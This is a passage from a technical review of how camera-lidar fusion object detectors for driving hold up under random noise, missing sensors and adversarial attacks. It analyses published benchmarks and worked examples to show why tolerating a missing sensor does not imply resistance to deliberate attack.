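The typical shift in the score is therefore $e\lVert w\rVert_2$, where the 2-norm $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that every change lowers the score. With the same limit $e$, the shift is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le e}\,|w\cdot\delta| = e\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = e\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

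The attacker's advantage is the ratio of the two norms, which depends on how evenly the weights are spread. If the score depends on a single value, the ratio is 1 and knowing the weights hardly helps. If all $n$ weights have the same magnitude, the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$. BEVFusion-MIT takes colour images of 256 by 704 pixels, each with 540,672 values, so the ratio would be about 735. Weights drawn at random from a bell curve still give about 587.

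Suppose the object's score is ten typical shifts above the threshold. Random noise would make the detector miss the object less than once in $10^{22}$ attempts, so any feasible test would show perfect tolerance. An attacker could hide the object with 10/735 of the noise's amplitude, or 1.4%. If the noise moved every value by 8 steps, the attacker would need to move about a ninth of the values by one step.

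By the same calculation, if a patch contains $k$ values with equal weights, an optimised pattern shifts the score $\sqrt{k}$ times as much as a random pattern of the same contrast, or about 74 times as much if the patch fills 1% of the image. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' patch tests on AVOD, in which only the optimised pattern hid any vehicles.

### How far away the nearest error is

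Real networks are not linear, but the argument still holds if they are roughly linear near a given image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured the distance from an image to the decision boundary, where two labels tie. They proved that if the boundary is flat, the distance in a random direction is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times the shortest distance, and they extended the result to boundaries with small enough curvature. A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise on an image that is very close to an error.

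Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $n$. This attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the minimum. With 1% of the directions, that is ten times the minimum, compared with 735 times for random noise in the image above. On four combinations of network and dataset, the measured distances were on average 0 to 10% above this prediction. They could not easily measure the curvature in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices showed nearly flat boundaries except where three labels meet. A printed patch is not a random set of directions, so the factor of ten does not carry over exactly. The result does suggest that an attacker who controls only part of the image is at little disadvantage.

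The strongest case that noise tolerance and robustness to attack are linked comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They add Gaussian noise, an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, to every value of an image. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it matters, and that part has standard deviation $s$ however many values the image has. The noisy image is misclassified if this part exceeds the distance $r$ to the boundary. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, the error rate $\mu$ fixes the distance:

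$$\mu = \Phi(-r/s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The whole noise vector is much longer, about $s\sqrt{n}$, or $735s$ for the image above. The table applies the formula to several error rates.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Length of noise vector ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 s | 574 |
| 1% | 2.33 s | 316 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 s | 238 |
| One in a million | 4.75 s | 155 |

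A classifier that is right on 99% of noisy images can thus have an error 316 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to that error. The level claim, that a tolerant detector also loses little under attack, therefore does not follow even in the simplest case.

The formula does support the ranking claim, though. If one network reaches a 1% error rate at twice the noise level of another, its nearest error is twice as far away. In this simple case, ranking networks by noise tolerance would also rank them correctly by robustness to attacks that limit the total length of the change.

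### How well real networks fit the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. An adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

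One of their examples shows how the formula can mislead, because noise results for one kind of error need not reveal the closest error. With noise of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found the class "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. Either the noise often produced this label too, which the paper does not report, or the boundary there is far from flat.

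A second result needs no assumption about the network. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share $\mu < 1/2$ of an image's noisy copies is misclassified, at least half of the copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A network that still makes mistakes in noise therefore cannot be perfectly secure, at least on the noisy images themselves. But tolerating noise does not guarantee security, because the theorem sets only a maximum distance. A flat boundary reaches that maximum, while a curved one can come much closer.

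Both papers study classifiers that give one label per image. In a detector, the nearest equivalent is the point at which an object's score falls below the reporting threshold. The formula could apply to each object separately, but neither paper tested this.

### Which corruptions the link covers

If the two kinds of robustness are linked, training for one should improve the other. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained on attacked images and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The table shows their accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over five levels of severity.

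| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise (up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of all tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy in noise, as the formula predicts, and noise training gave some protection against attack, though less than adversarial training did. Both methods helped with glass blur but did worse than ordinary training in fog and low contrast. Fog and low contrast change large areas of the image together, which independent noise on each value models poorly. Training with stronger noise, up to 0.4, lowered average accuracy to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary classifier.

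A model that tolerates noise on some inputs can do much worse on very similar ones. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on Gaussian noise, and it reached 57% accuracy on the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 10% on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

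Later work on random noise supports this. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, trained classifiers on several kinds of random noise and tested them on 19 corruptions, 15 of which are not noise. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR, training with one kind of noise reduced the average error across the 19 corruptions from 51.3% to 46.3%, but the error on the 15 non-noise corruptions rose slightly, from 46.2% to 46.4%. Training with a mixture of noise types lowered it to 41.8%.

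The formula applies even less to a missing camera, because a blank image is far from any real photograph. Neither the error rate under small random noise around a normal image nor the distance from that image to the nearest error shows how the network responds to a blank image.

A model can also resist attacks but tolerate noise poorly. An adversarially trained classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, resists small attacks but is 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. The adversarially trained classifier appears to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but breaks the near-linearity that the formula depends on.

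Noise tests still help expose defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had only made errors harder for an attacker's search to find, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. There is reason to doubt a claimed defence against small changes if it does not improve accuracy in noise, though the MNIST case shows that such a defence can still work.

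### Comparisons across many models

Recent benchmarks include enough models to check whether corruption and attack results are correlated. For *PRBench* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained 229 classifiers with 13 training methods. The table gives their results for one network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The noise columns show the average share of random changes that leave the classifier's label correct, with each pixel value changed by up to 0.03 or 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

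| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks perform almost identically in the weaker noise, but under attack the noise-trained network fails on every image and the adversarially trained one on just over half. Only the stronger noise separates them, which suggests that a harder noise test is more informative, but it also separates the first two networks by 23 points even though both score zero under attack.

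The noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly before noise is added, while the AutoAttack column counts all images. Multiplying the weaker-noise scores by clean accuracy converts them to shares of all images, roughly 93% for the noise-trained network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. A developer who ranked the networks by these converted scores would put them in the wrong order for attacks. Across the benchmark, Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also makes networks robust to random changes, and that the reverse does not hold.

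The connection is even weaker in object detectors. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 61 camera-based detectors on everyday photographs under PGD-type attacks and under corruptions, measuring robustness to corruption by the worst mAP over all corruptions at one severity. Detectors with higher clean accuracy also did better under corruption, but robustness to corruption did not correlate with robustness to attack. Some corruptions, such as simulated motion blur, reduced nearly every detector's mAP to almost zero, and according to the paper such low scores hardly allow conclusions. The paper also reports consistent findings when it uses averages instead of worst cases, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

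The same benchmark covers 76 networks for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. For these, the correlation was positive but not strong when the limit on the attack was the total length of the change, as in Ford's formula. When the limit was instead on the change to each value, almost every network failed completely, leaving no variation to compare.

This floor effect also limits a result in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). The experiment passed the features of image classifiers through a layer of varying width. As the layer narrowed, clean accuracy fell and accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images dropped from 77.2% to 50.2%, while robustness to attack stayed low throughout. The drop in accuracy on corrupted images evidently reflected a loss of general ability, which made no visible difference under attack. None of these comparisons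 includes lidar, so they apply at most to the image side of a fusion detector.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

An average hides rare failures, and a maximum can depend on a single input that would never occur by chance. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale between the two. With $\delta$ drawn at random from the allowed changes, the loss for one image is

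$$R_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)^{q}\Big)^{1/q}$$

When $q=1$, $R_q$ is the average loss under random changes, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum loss. Suppose one change in a million causes a loss of 1 and all others cause none. Then $R_1$ is 0.000001, $R_{10}$ is 0.25 and $R_{100}$ is 0.87. With a large $q$, $R_q$ is therefore sensitive to rare failures, but it is hard to estimate because simple random sampling seldom finds the failures that determine most of its value.

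Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) consider training against the worst case too conservative. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, they instead tolerate errors on a small share $\rho$ of the random changes around each image. This is a reasonable standard for benign faults, where the failure rate matters, but it stays close to the average case when the input has many dimensions. For the linear score with equal weights, a tolerance of 1% excludes shifts beyond 2.33 times the typical one, and a tolerance of one in a million excludes those beyond 4.75 times. The attacker's shift is 735 times the typical one, so both tolerances exclude it.

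The PRBench results show the same gap in a real network. For 94.9% of the images that the noise-trained ResNet-18 classified correctly, at least 99% of random changes of up to 0.03 left the label correct, but the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was zero.

Researchers in 2026 still treat tolerance of random noise and worst-case robustness as separate goals. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir train classifiers on attacked images but give less weight to those with the highest loss, so that the network does not concentrate on extreme cases. The trained network withstands a larger share of random changes. However, the images given less weight are the ones closest to what an attacker would look for when optimising a patch against a detector.

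## Why a missing sensor is an easier case than a deceived one

In any network, even one with a single sensor, robustness to random noise differs from robustness to a change chosen by an attacker. Fusion adds a second distinction, between losing a sensor's data and receiving false data from it.

When every camera fails, the image backbone receives the same placeholder in every scene, so it always produces the same features. The layers after fusion can learn to work around these features if training includes them, as it did for SB-BEVFusion.

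The features of an attacked image vary from scene to scene, unlike the constant input from a missing camera. They have the same form as genuine features, so the network applies the weights it learned for working cameras. It could ignore the false features only if it could distinguish them from real ones.

### How one altered feature spreads

Cheng and colleagues use a very small network to explain why an attack on the camera alone can work. It has two image features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and three lidar features, $b_1$ to $b_3$. The fusion layer stacks the five numbers and computes three fused features, each a weighted sum of all five:

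$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{2} w_{i,j}\,a_j + \sum_{j=1}^{3} w_{i,2+j}\,b_j \qquad (i = 1,2,3)$$

Suppose that a patch changes the first image feature from $a_1$ to $a_1 + \Delta$ and leaves everything else alone. The fused features become

$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i,1}\,\Delta \qquad (i = 1,2,3)$$

The lidar features are as accurate as before, but all three fused features have changed, unless one of the weights is zero. Later layers receive only the fused features, so they have no clean copy of the lidar data. The damage depends on the weights and on how the layers are connected. If the network passed only $a_2$ to the fusion layer, a change to $a_1$ would have no effect.

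The same formula describes a missing camera. If a blank image produces image features of zero, the camera failure changes $a_1$ by $-a_1$ and $a_2$ by $-a_2$. A missing-camera test measures the effect of that one change, but an attacker can choose from all the changes that a patch or altered pixels can produce, and some may be larger or point in a more harmful direction.

Some of the lidar information survives. A change to $a_1$ shifts the fused features along one fixed direction, given by the three weights $w_{1,1}$, $w_{2,1}$ and $w_{3,1}$, and any combination of fused features at right angles to that direction keeps its value. Even if the attacker controls both image features, one direction in the three-dimensional fused space is unaffected. A detection head that read only that direction would be immune to changes in the camera input, but it would also get no benefit from the camera, and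 ordinary training favors using the camera.

Cheng and colleagues also work out how strongly a single pixel $x$ affects the attacker's loss $L$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_{j=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k}\,w_{k,j}\Big)\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a camera pixel is the product of the fused features' effect on the loss, the fusion weights, and the image backbone's response to that pixel. Even when the fusion weight is low, the gradient can still be large if the backbone responds strongly to small changes in the image. Blanking the cameras gives some information about the weights, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker can change the image features.

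This derivation shows that a camera attack can reach the output of a single linear layer. Real detectors have many nonlinear layers, and only experiments can measure how much of the change remains after them.

Other fusion designs also let false image data through. Some data-level detectors turn pixels into virtual 3D points and add them to the laser scan, so a change to the image changes the point cloud. In decision-level fusion, the effect of an attack depends on how the merging rule weighs the two sensors. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Hallyburton and colleagues' lidar attack worked on Baidu's Apollo because Apollo gives more weight to lidar.

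### A worked example with two sensors

A detector with a single score is enough to separate tolerance of absence from resistance to attack. Let $u$ be the camera's evidence for an object and $v$ the lidar's, and let the detector report the object if

$$s = 0.3\,u + 0.7\,v \;\ge\; 0.5$$

Both values are normally 1 when an object is present. A value of 0 means no evidence either way, and a negative value means evidence that the space is empty. The lidar works perfectly in every row of the table.

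| Camera | Camera value | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1.0 | found |
| Missing | 0 | 0.7 | found |
| Noisy (standard deviation 1) | 1 on average | 1.0 on average | missed about 5% of the time |
| Attacked | −2 | 0.1 | always missed |
| Attacked, with a lower limit of −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 | found |

The detector loses the object when the camera value falls below −0.67. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes the value that low in about 5% of frames. With a standard deviation of 0.3, this would happen about once in 70 million frames, so a noise test would not reveal the failure. An attacker who can push the value to −2 makes the detector lose the object every time.

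The last row adds a rule that replaces any camera value below −0.5 with −0.5. The camera can then lower the score by at most 0.15, and the lidar's 0.7 is enough to keep the object above the threshold. This property, called bounded influence, limits how much the camera can change the result, whatever value it delivers.

The detectors with and without the limit both score 1.0 on clean data and 0.7 with a missing camera. A missing-camera test therefore cannot distinguish them, although only the one with the limit resists every camera attack on this object. Bounded influence protects the detector, and tolerating a missing sensor is not evidence of it.

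A detector can become more tolerant of a missing sensor and easier to attack at the same time. Suppose a second detector gives each sensor a weight of 0.5 while both work, and uses only the lidar when it recognises that the camera is blank. With the camera missing, it scores 1.0, compared with 0.7 for the first detector. But if an attacker pushes the camera value to −0.1, it scores 0.45 and misses the object, while the first detector still scores 0.67. SB-BEVFusion's averaging rule has this general form, but the model's layers are far more complex than a single average, so the example does not predict how the model would perform under attack.

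Lowering the camera's weight makes an attack harder but does not cap the camera's influence. With weights of 0.1 for the camera and 0.9 for the lidar, an attacker would have to push the camera value below −4. Whether an attacker can do that depends on how far a patch can move the features.

Limiting the camera value does not protect every object. Preventing invented objects requires an upper limit too, for example 1.5, which keeps the score at or below 0.45 when the lidar value is 0. With both limits in place, the camera can neither hide an object for which the lidar value is 1 nor invent one where it is 0. It still decides uncertain cases, such as a distant pedestrian with few laser points and a lidar value of 0.5, for which the score can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. An attacker can therefore still hide the objects about which the camera adds useful information.

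No fix to the example can work for both sensors at once. Suppose that the camera detects an object and the lidar detects only empty space. Either an attacker has hidden a real object from the lidar, or an attacker has made the camera detect one that does not exist. Both attacks produce the same two values, so no rule that uses only these values can be right every time. Cheng and colleagues similarly note that when a defence raises an alarm because the sensors disagree, it remains unclear which sensor the vehicle should trust.

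### Where images enter the detector

In real detectors, the camera's influence depends partly on the stage at which image features enter. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why BEVFusion-MIT did worse than TransFusion under image attacks but better under point cloud attacks. BEVFusion-MIT merges both sensors into one map and searches that map for objects, so false image features affect every later step. TransFusion, they argue, uses only lidar features to propose objects and adds image features afterwards.

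This is too simple for the full TransFusion model, which also uses images to choose candidates, but the difference is still real. TransFusion refines each box mainly with image features from near the box's centre, and a patch on an empty stretch of road is far from most of these centres. BEVFusion-MIT puts all of the patch's features into the map that the detector searches. This fits the finding that the road patch harmed both BEVFusion detectors but did not affect TransFusion.

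Cheng and colleagues think the image backbone better explains the difference. TransFusion, DeepInteraction and UVTR, which are sensitive mostly where there are objects, use ResNet, a convolutional network whose filters usually cover 3 by 3 pixels. Both BEVFusion detectors, which are sensitive across the whole image, use Swin Transformer, which relates distant parts of an image through attention. A patch on the road can therefore alter the features of a pedestrian elsewhere in the image.

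The two BEVFusion detectors share the backbone and the early merging of maps, so comparing them with the others cannot show which of these features is responsible. Cheng and colleagues therefore retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet50 and kept the rest of the design. The sensitive areas then lay more on objects, which is good evidence that the backbone matters. The researchers recommend ResNet50 as the safer choice.

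The evidence for that recommendation is incomplete, because the paper compares only the maps of sensitive areas and reports no attack scores for the retrained detector. The backbone also seems to affect where a patch works more than how much harm it does there. A patch on the target vehicle worked against all six detectors, and TransFusion, which uses ResNet, lost the largest share of its score. In the terms of the worked example, ResNet limits which pixels can change the camera value for an object, but not how large that value can be.

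Zhu and colleagues also examined the bird's-eye-view map itself as a possible cause of vulnerability. They compared BEVFormer, which builds such a map, with DETR3D, which does not. Both use only cameras and have the same ResNet101 backbone. PGD changes of at most 1 on the 0 to 255 scale altered the backbone features of the two detectors by almost the same amount (a normalised error of 4.80 for BEVFormer and 4.75 for DETR3D over 200 samples), so they concluded that any difference in robustness must arise after the backbone. In one example they visualised, the attack produced strong activations in empty parts of BEVFormer's map, and the detector reported many false objects there. They argue that a map of the whole surroundings contains many redundant features that an attacker can corrupt.

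This mechanism is plausible but has limited support. At the attack strength analysed, both detectors had almost stopped working, with an mAP of 1.6 for BEVFormer and 1.8 for DETR3D, so there was little difference to explain. The difference is clearer at a tenth of that strength, where BEVFormer scored 15.7 and DETR3D 19.5, although BEVFormer was more accurate on clean images. The analysis also leaves out the fusion detectors. In BEVFusion-MIT, an empty area in the lidar map might suppress a false activation in the camera map, or the blending layers might pass the activation on.

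### Whether the weak point is the sensor that the network prefers

Architecture determines which routes an attack can take, and training determines how much the network uses each one. In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-Modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) derive a guarantee that shows the role of both architecture and training. They study classifiers in which each of two modalities has its own encoder and a final linear layer combines the features.

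For a given input, let $g_m$ be the margin of modality $m$, a measure of how clearly its features favour the correct class over the closest rival. Let $w_m$ be the weight of that margin in the joint decision, and $\beta$ a constant. The lead of the correct class is then $w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \beta$. Finally, let $\tau_m$ be the modality's sensitivity, the most that its margin can change per unit of change in its input. A change of length $r$ in modality $m$ alone can reduce the lead by at most $w_m\tau_m r$, so the decision cannot flip until

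$$r \;\ge\; \frac{w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \beta}{w_m\,\tau_m}$$

If an attacker changes both inputs, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{(w_1\tau_1)^2 + (w_2\tau_2)^2}$. Yang and colleagues call the product $w_m\tau_m$ the vulnerability indicator of modality $m$. The numerator is the same whichever modality is attacked, so the modality with the larger indicator has the weaker guarantee.

They then argue that joint training tends to create an imbalance. If one modality is easy to learn from, the network relies on it and learns less from the other. The neglected modality's margin stays small, which lowers the numerator for every attack. The preferred modality gets a large weight, and if it is also sensitive, its indicator becomes much larger than the other's, so attacks on it should work best.

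Cheng and colleagues claim instead that the weakest link of a fusion detector is its most vulnerable modality, even if that modality contributes less. Their example is the camera, which contributes less, since the lidar-only versions of the detectors they list are nearly as accurate as most of the fusion versions.

The indicator reconciles much of this disagreement because it includes both a sensor's weight and its sensitivity. In the worked example, the lead is 0.5. If, to use invented sensitivities, the camera value can change by up to 10 per unit of change in its input and the lidar value by up to 1, the indicators are 3 for the camera and 0.7 for the lidar, and the guaranteed distances are 0.17 and 0.71. The camera is the weaker sensor even though it has less than half the lidar's weight, and it would be weaker whenever its sensitivity was more than 2.3 times the lidar's.

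If a blank camera has a margin of zero and modality 2 is the lidar, the detector tolerates a missing camera when $w_2 g_2 + \beta > 0$. Here the left side is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the detector passes. The condition does not include the camera's sensitivity $\tau_1$.

Yang and colleagues tested their argument on the images and sound of Kinetics-Sounds, a set of ten-second video clips of 31 human actions. The table gives accuracy in percent when one modality is under PGD attack, with the perturbation limited to a total length of 1, and when that modality is removed. Joint training is the ordinary method, and CRMT is their own.

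| Training | Clean | Images attacked | Images missing | Sound attacked | Sound missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 64.3 | 61.6 | 48.0 | 11.0 | 23.0 |
| Joint, adversarial | 65.6 | 63.2 | 48.2 | 36.9 | 26.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 68.2 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 59.1 |
| CRMT, adversarial | 76.2 | 69.8 | 54.7 | 46.4 | 62.6 |

The jointly trained network relies more on sound than on images, since removing sound lowers its performance more, and attacks on sound are far more effective. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' argument. Attacking sound is worse than removing it (11.0 against 23.0), but attacking images is much milder than removing them (61.6 against 48.0). The bound claim therefore holds for only one of the network's two inputs.

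The CRMT rows are harder to explain by preference alone. After this training, removing images hurts performance more than removing sound does, so by the removal test the network now depends more on images. Yet attacks on sound are still much more effective than attacks on images. This could be because the network is highly sensitive to changes in sound, or because the attack limit allows more harmful changes to sound than to images, since a change of length 1 is not necessarily equivalent in the two.

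Another of Yang and colleagues' experiments is closer to the camera–lidar case. On Food101, a food-classification dataset of images with text, a jointly trained network reached 82.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 5.0% without text but only to 78.3% without images, so the network clearly relied more on text. Attacking only the images reduced accuracy to 72.8%, a loss of 9.4 points, compared with 3.9 for removing them. Cheng and colleagues would expect this greater loss from attacking the less important input than from removing it. Yang and colleagues did not attack the text, because their methods need continuous data, so the experiment does not show which input was more vulnerable to attack.

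The evidence from driving is also mixed. AVOD relied mainly on lidar and was easy to attack through the camera, which supports Cheng and colleagues. Sensor preference predicts the result better when detectors are compared with each other, as with BEVFusion-MIT and TransFusion. Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, so their results show that it is a weak point in all six detectors, but not that it is weaker than the lidar.

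A small guaranteed distance also does not prove that a harmful change exists at that distance, because the sensitivity $\tau_m$ is a maximum that the attacker may not reach. In its main form, the theorem assumes that the modalities meet only in the last layer. Yang and colleagues extend it to earlier fusion, where a change in one input can move both margins, and the denominator gains a term for each. The extension is closer to TransFusion, where images can affect which candidates the lidar-based part examines. However, Yang and colleagues did not calculate the guarantee for any object detector.

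### Training for larger margins and balanced weights

Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) is designed to enlarge the guarantee directly. Ordinary training ties margins and weights together, because both depend on the same final layer. Yang and colleagues separate them. Within each modality, they give each class a direction of length 1 at right angles to those of the other classes, and they use a separate set of numbers to determine how much each modality counts for each class.

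Training then has two steps. The first adds a penalty to the usual loss that increases the smaller of the two margins, so that the network also learns from the neglected modality. The second freezes everything except the weights and adjusts them to increase the average guaranteed distance. In tests on UCF101, a dataset of action videos, the separated design alone did not improve robustness, but each training step did.

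On Kinetics-Sounds, the method raised accuracy by 36 points when sound was missing and by 22 points when sound was attacked, even though training included no attacked examples. It reduced the network's dependence on one input, in line with the theory. However, the CRMT network still scored much higher with sound removed (59.1%) than with sound under attack (32.7%).

The gains were much smaller where the modalities interact earlier. For a transformer trained on VGGSound, a larger audio–video dataset, Yang and colleagues could apply only the first step, because each internal feature depends on both inputs. Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.7% under an attack on sound and fell from 43.1% to 42.8% under an attack on images. On Food101, accuracy under the image attack rose from 72.8% to 73.1%. Most fusion detectors also combine the sensors well before the last layer, so these smaller gains probably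 better indicate how much CRMT would help them.

### Dependencies that form during training

A network can easily learn to handle a fixed blank input, but only if its training includes one. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, tested this with models that classify pairs of text and images. In 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, a model trained and tested with both inputs did best, a matched model given a null image throughout training and testing came second, and the jointly trained model tested without images came last.

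Removing images lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by an average of 4.7 points, with losses ranging from 0.1 to 20.3. The loss tended to be larger in models that combine the inputs through cross-attention than in those that use gates or simple averaging. TransFusion fits this pattern, as it scored lower with its cameras blanked than its lidar-only version did.

Sui and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. For each layer, they measured the average angle between the input directions to which it responds most strongly in the jointly trained model and those in the text-only model. Larger angles in the layers that combine text and images went with larger losses, with a correlation of 0.91 over the 27 combinations once the results were scaled within each family of models. In the model with the 20.3-point loss, the angle was about 16 degrees in a cross-attention layer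 and 2 degrees in the final classifier.

A correlation doesn't show whether the rotation causes the loss, but the repair method helps test this. It turns the main input directions of one chosen layer back towards those of the text-only model and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. In the model with the largest loss, this recovered 8.1 points without images and lowered performance by 0.1 points with both inputs. On BLIP-2, a large vision–language model, the gain was only 0.01 points, perhaps because the dependence on images is spread over many layers. The rotated layer therefore appears to account for part of the loss in some models.

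Retraining the same model on examples with and without images recovered 13.6 points, about two thirds of the loss, but lost 0.9 points when both inputs were present. This suggests that a network can largely learn to cope with a single fixed blank. Sui and colleagues tested no attacks, and a small loss without images may mean that the network gives images little influence, which would also limit the harm from a false image. Or the network may have learned to handle the blank while still giving images a large influence, as the switching detector in the worked example does.

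## Whether training for sensor failure also protects against attack

Developers of failure-tolerant detectors blank one sensor in some training scenes, and the detectors then usually still work when that sensor is missing. None of these scenes contains a false image or a false laser point. But this training changes the whole network, so it could still make a detector harder to attack, for example by reducing its dependence on the camera.

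### What each kind of training minimises

Training with randomly dropped sensors, or sensor dropout, presents each scene in one of three forms: complete, without camera data, or without lidar data. Let these forms occur with probabilities $p_0$, $p_c$ and $p_l$, and let $x_0$ and $l_0$ be the placeholders for missing data. Training then looks for the network $f$ that minimises

$$J_{\text{drop}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,l,y)\sim D}\Big[p_0\,\ell\big(f(x,l),y\big) + p_c\,\ell\big(f(x_0,l),y\big) + p_l\,\ell\big(f(x,l_0),y\big)\Big]$$

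Adversarial training instead minimises the attack loss $R_{\text{att}}(f)$, the average over scenes of the loss at the worst input in the attack set $A(x,l)$. In practice, developers run a short search such as FGSM or PGD on each training example and update the network on the input it finds.

The dropout objective is a weighted average of the clean loss and the two missing-modality losses, so a low value limits all three. If $J_{\text{drop}}$ is 0.1 and a quarter of the scenes lack camera data, the missing-camera loss can be at most 0.4. The average does not include attacked inputs. It uses the loss at only three inputs per scene, whereas changing each value of a single camera image by at most one step can produce up to $3^{540{,}672}$ different images. Two networks can give the same outputs on those three inputs for every scene, and so have the same $J_{\text{drop}}$, while one of them misses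 every object when a few pixels change.

Adversarial training limits the missing-camera loss only if the attack set $A$ contains the blank image. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 8 intensity levels cannot produce that image, so a network trained against such attacks may still fail when a camera stops working.

Removing data can be an attack if someone chooses what to remove. Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, tested this on models that combine images with text. They first took 100 images and covered by hand the parts that seemed to link each picture to the question about it. Covering an average of 7.25% of the image made half of the answers wrong. They then used an algorithm that searches for the data points that most affect the fused features. In the worst case, it reached a 100% success rate after removing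 1.16% of the input. They also found ordinary adversarial training insufficient against it. Sensor dropout removes everything from one sensor, and random corruption removes points without regard to their importance, so neither does much to prepare a network for targeted removal.

### Training on noise in one sensor

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, start from a model simple enough to solve. The target depends on some features that only the first sensor records, some that only the second records, and some that both record:

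$$y = \beta_1\cdot z_1 + \beta_2\cdot z_2 + \beta_3\cdot z_3$$

A linear fusion model can read the shared features $z_3$ from either sensor. It gives them the weights $g_1$ in the first sensor and $g_2$ in the second, and on clean data every split with $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$ is equally accurate. The splits differ when one sensor is noisy. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ affects each value from sensor $i$, and if an attacker may move each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the output shifts by

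$$\text{noise: } \sigma\sqrt{\lVert\beta_i\rVert_2^2 + \lVert g_i\rVert_2^2} \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \varepsilon\big(\lVert\beta_i\rVert_1 + \lVert g_i\rVert_1\big)$$

Kim and Ghosh propose minimising the loss for whichever sensor does worse, which they call the MaxSSN loss. When the two private parts $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ carry the same weight, dividing $\beta_3$ evenly is the best choice against noise. In their appendix, they solve the problem for attacks, where the even split is also among the best choices.

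To see how much this helps, suppose each sensor has 2,500 private features, the sensors share 10,000, and every weight is 0.01.

| Shared weight | Typical shift from noise, worse sensor | Largest shift from attack, worse sensor |
|---|---|---|
| All on one sensor | 1.12 σ | 125 ε |
| Split evenly | 0.71 σ | 75 ε |

Sensor dropout also favours the even split. Blanking a sensor removes its whole contribution, and if the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise formula with $\sigma = 1$ gives the typical size of that contribution. So in this model, training for sensor failure weakens attacks, here by 40%. But the gain over relying on one sensor is at most a factor of two, and the attacker's shift is still about a hundred times the shift from noise of the same size.

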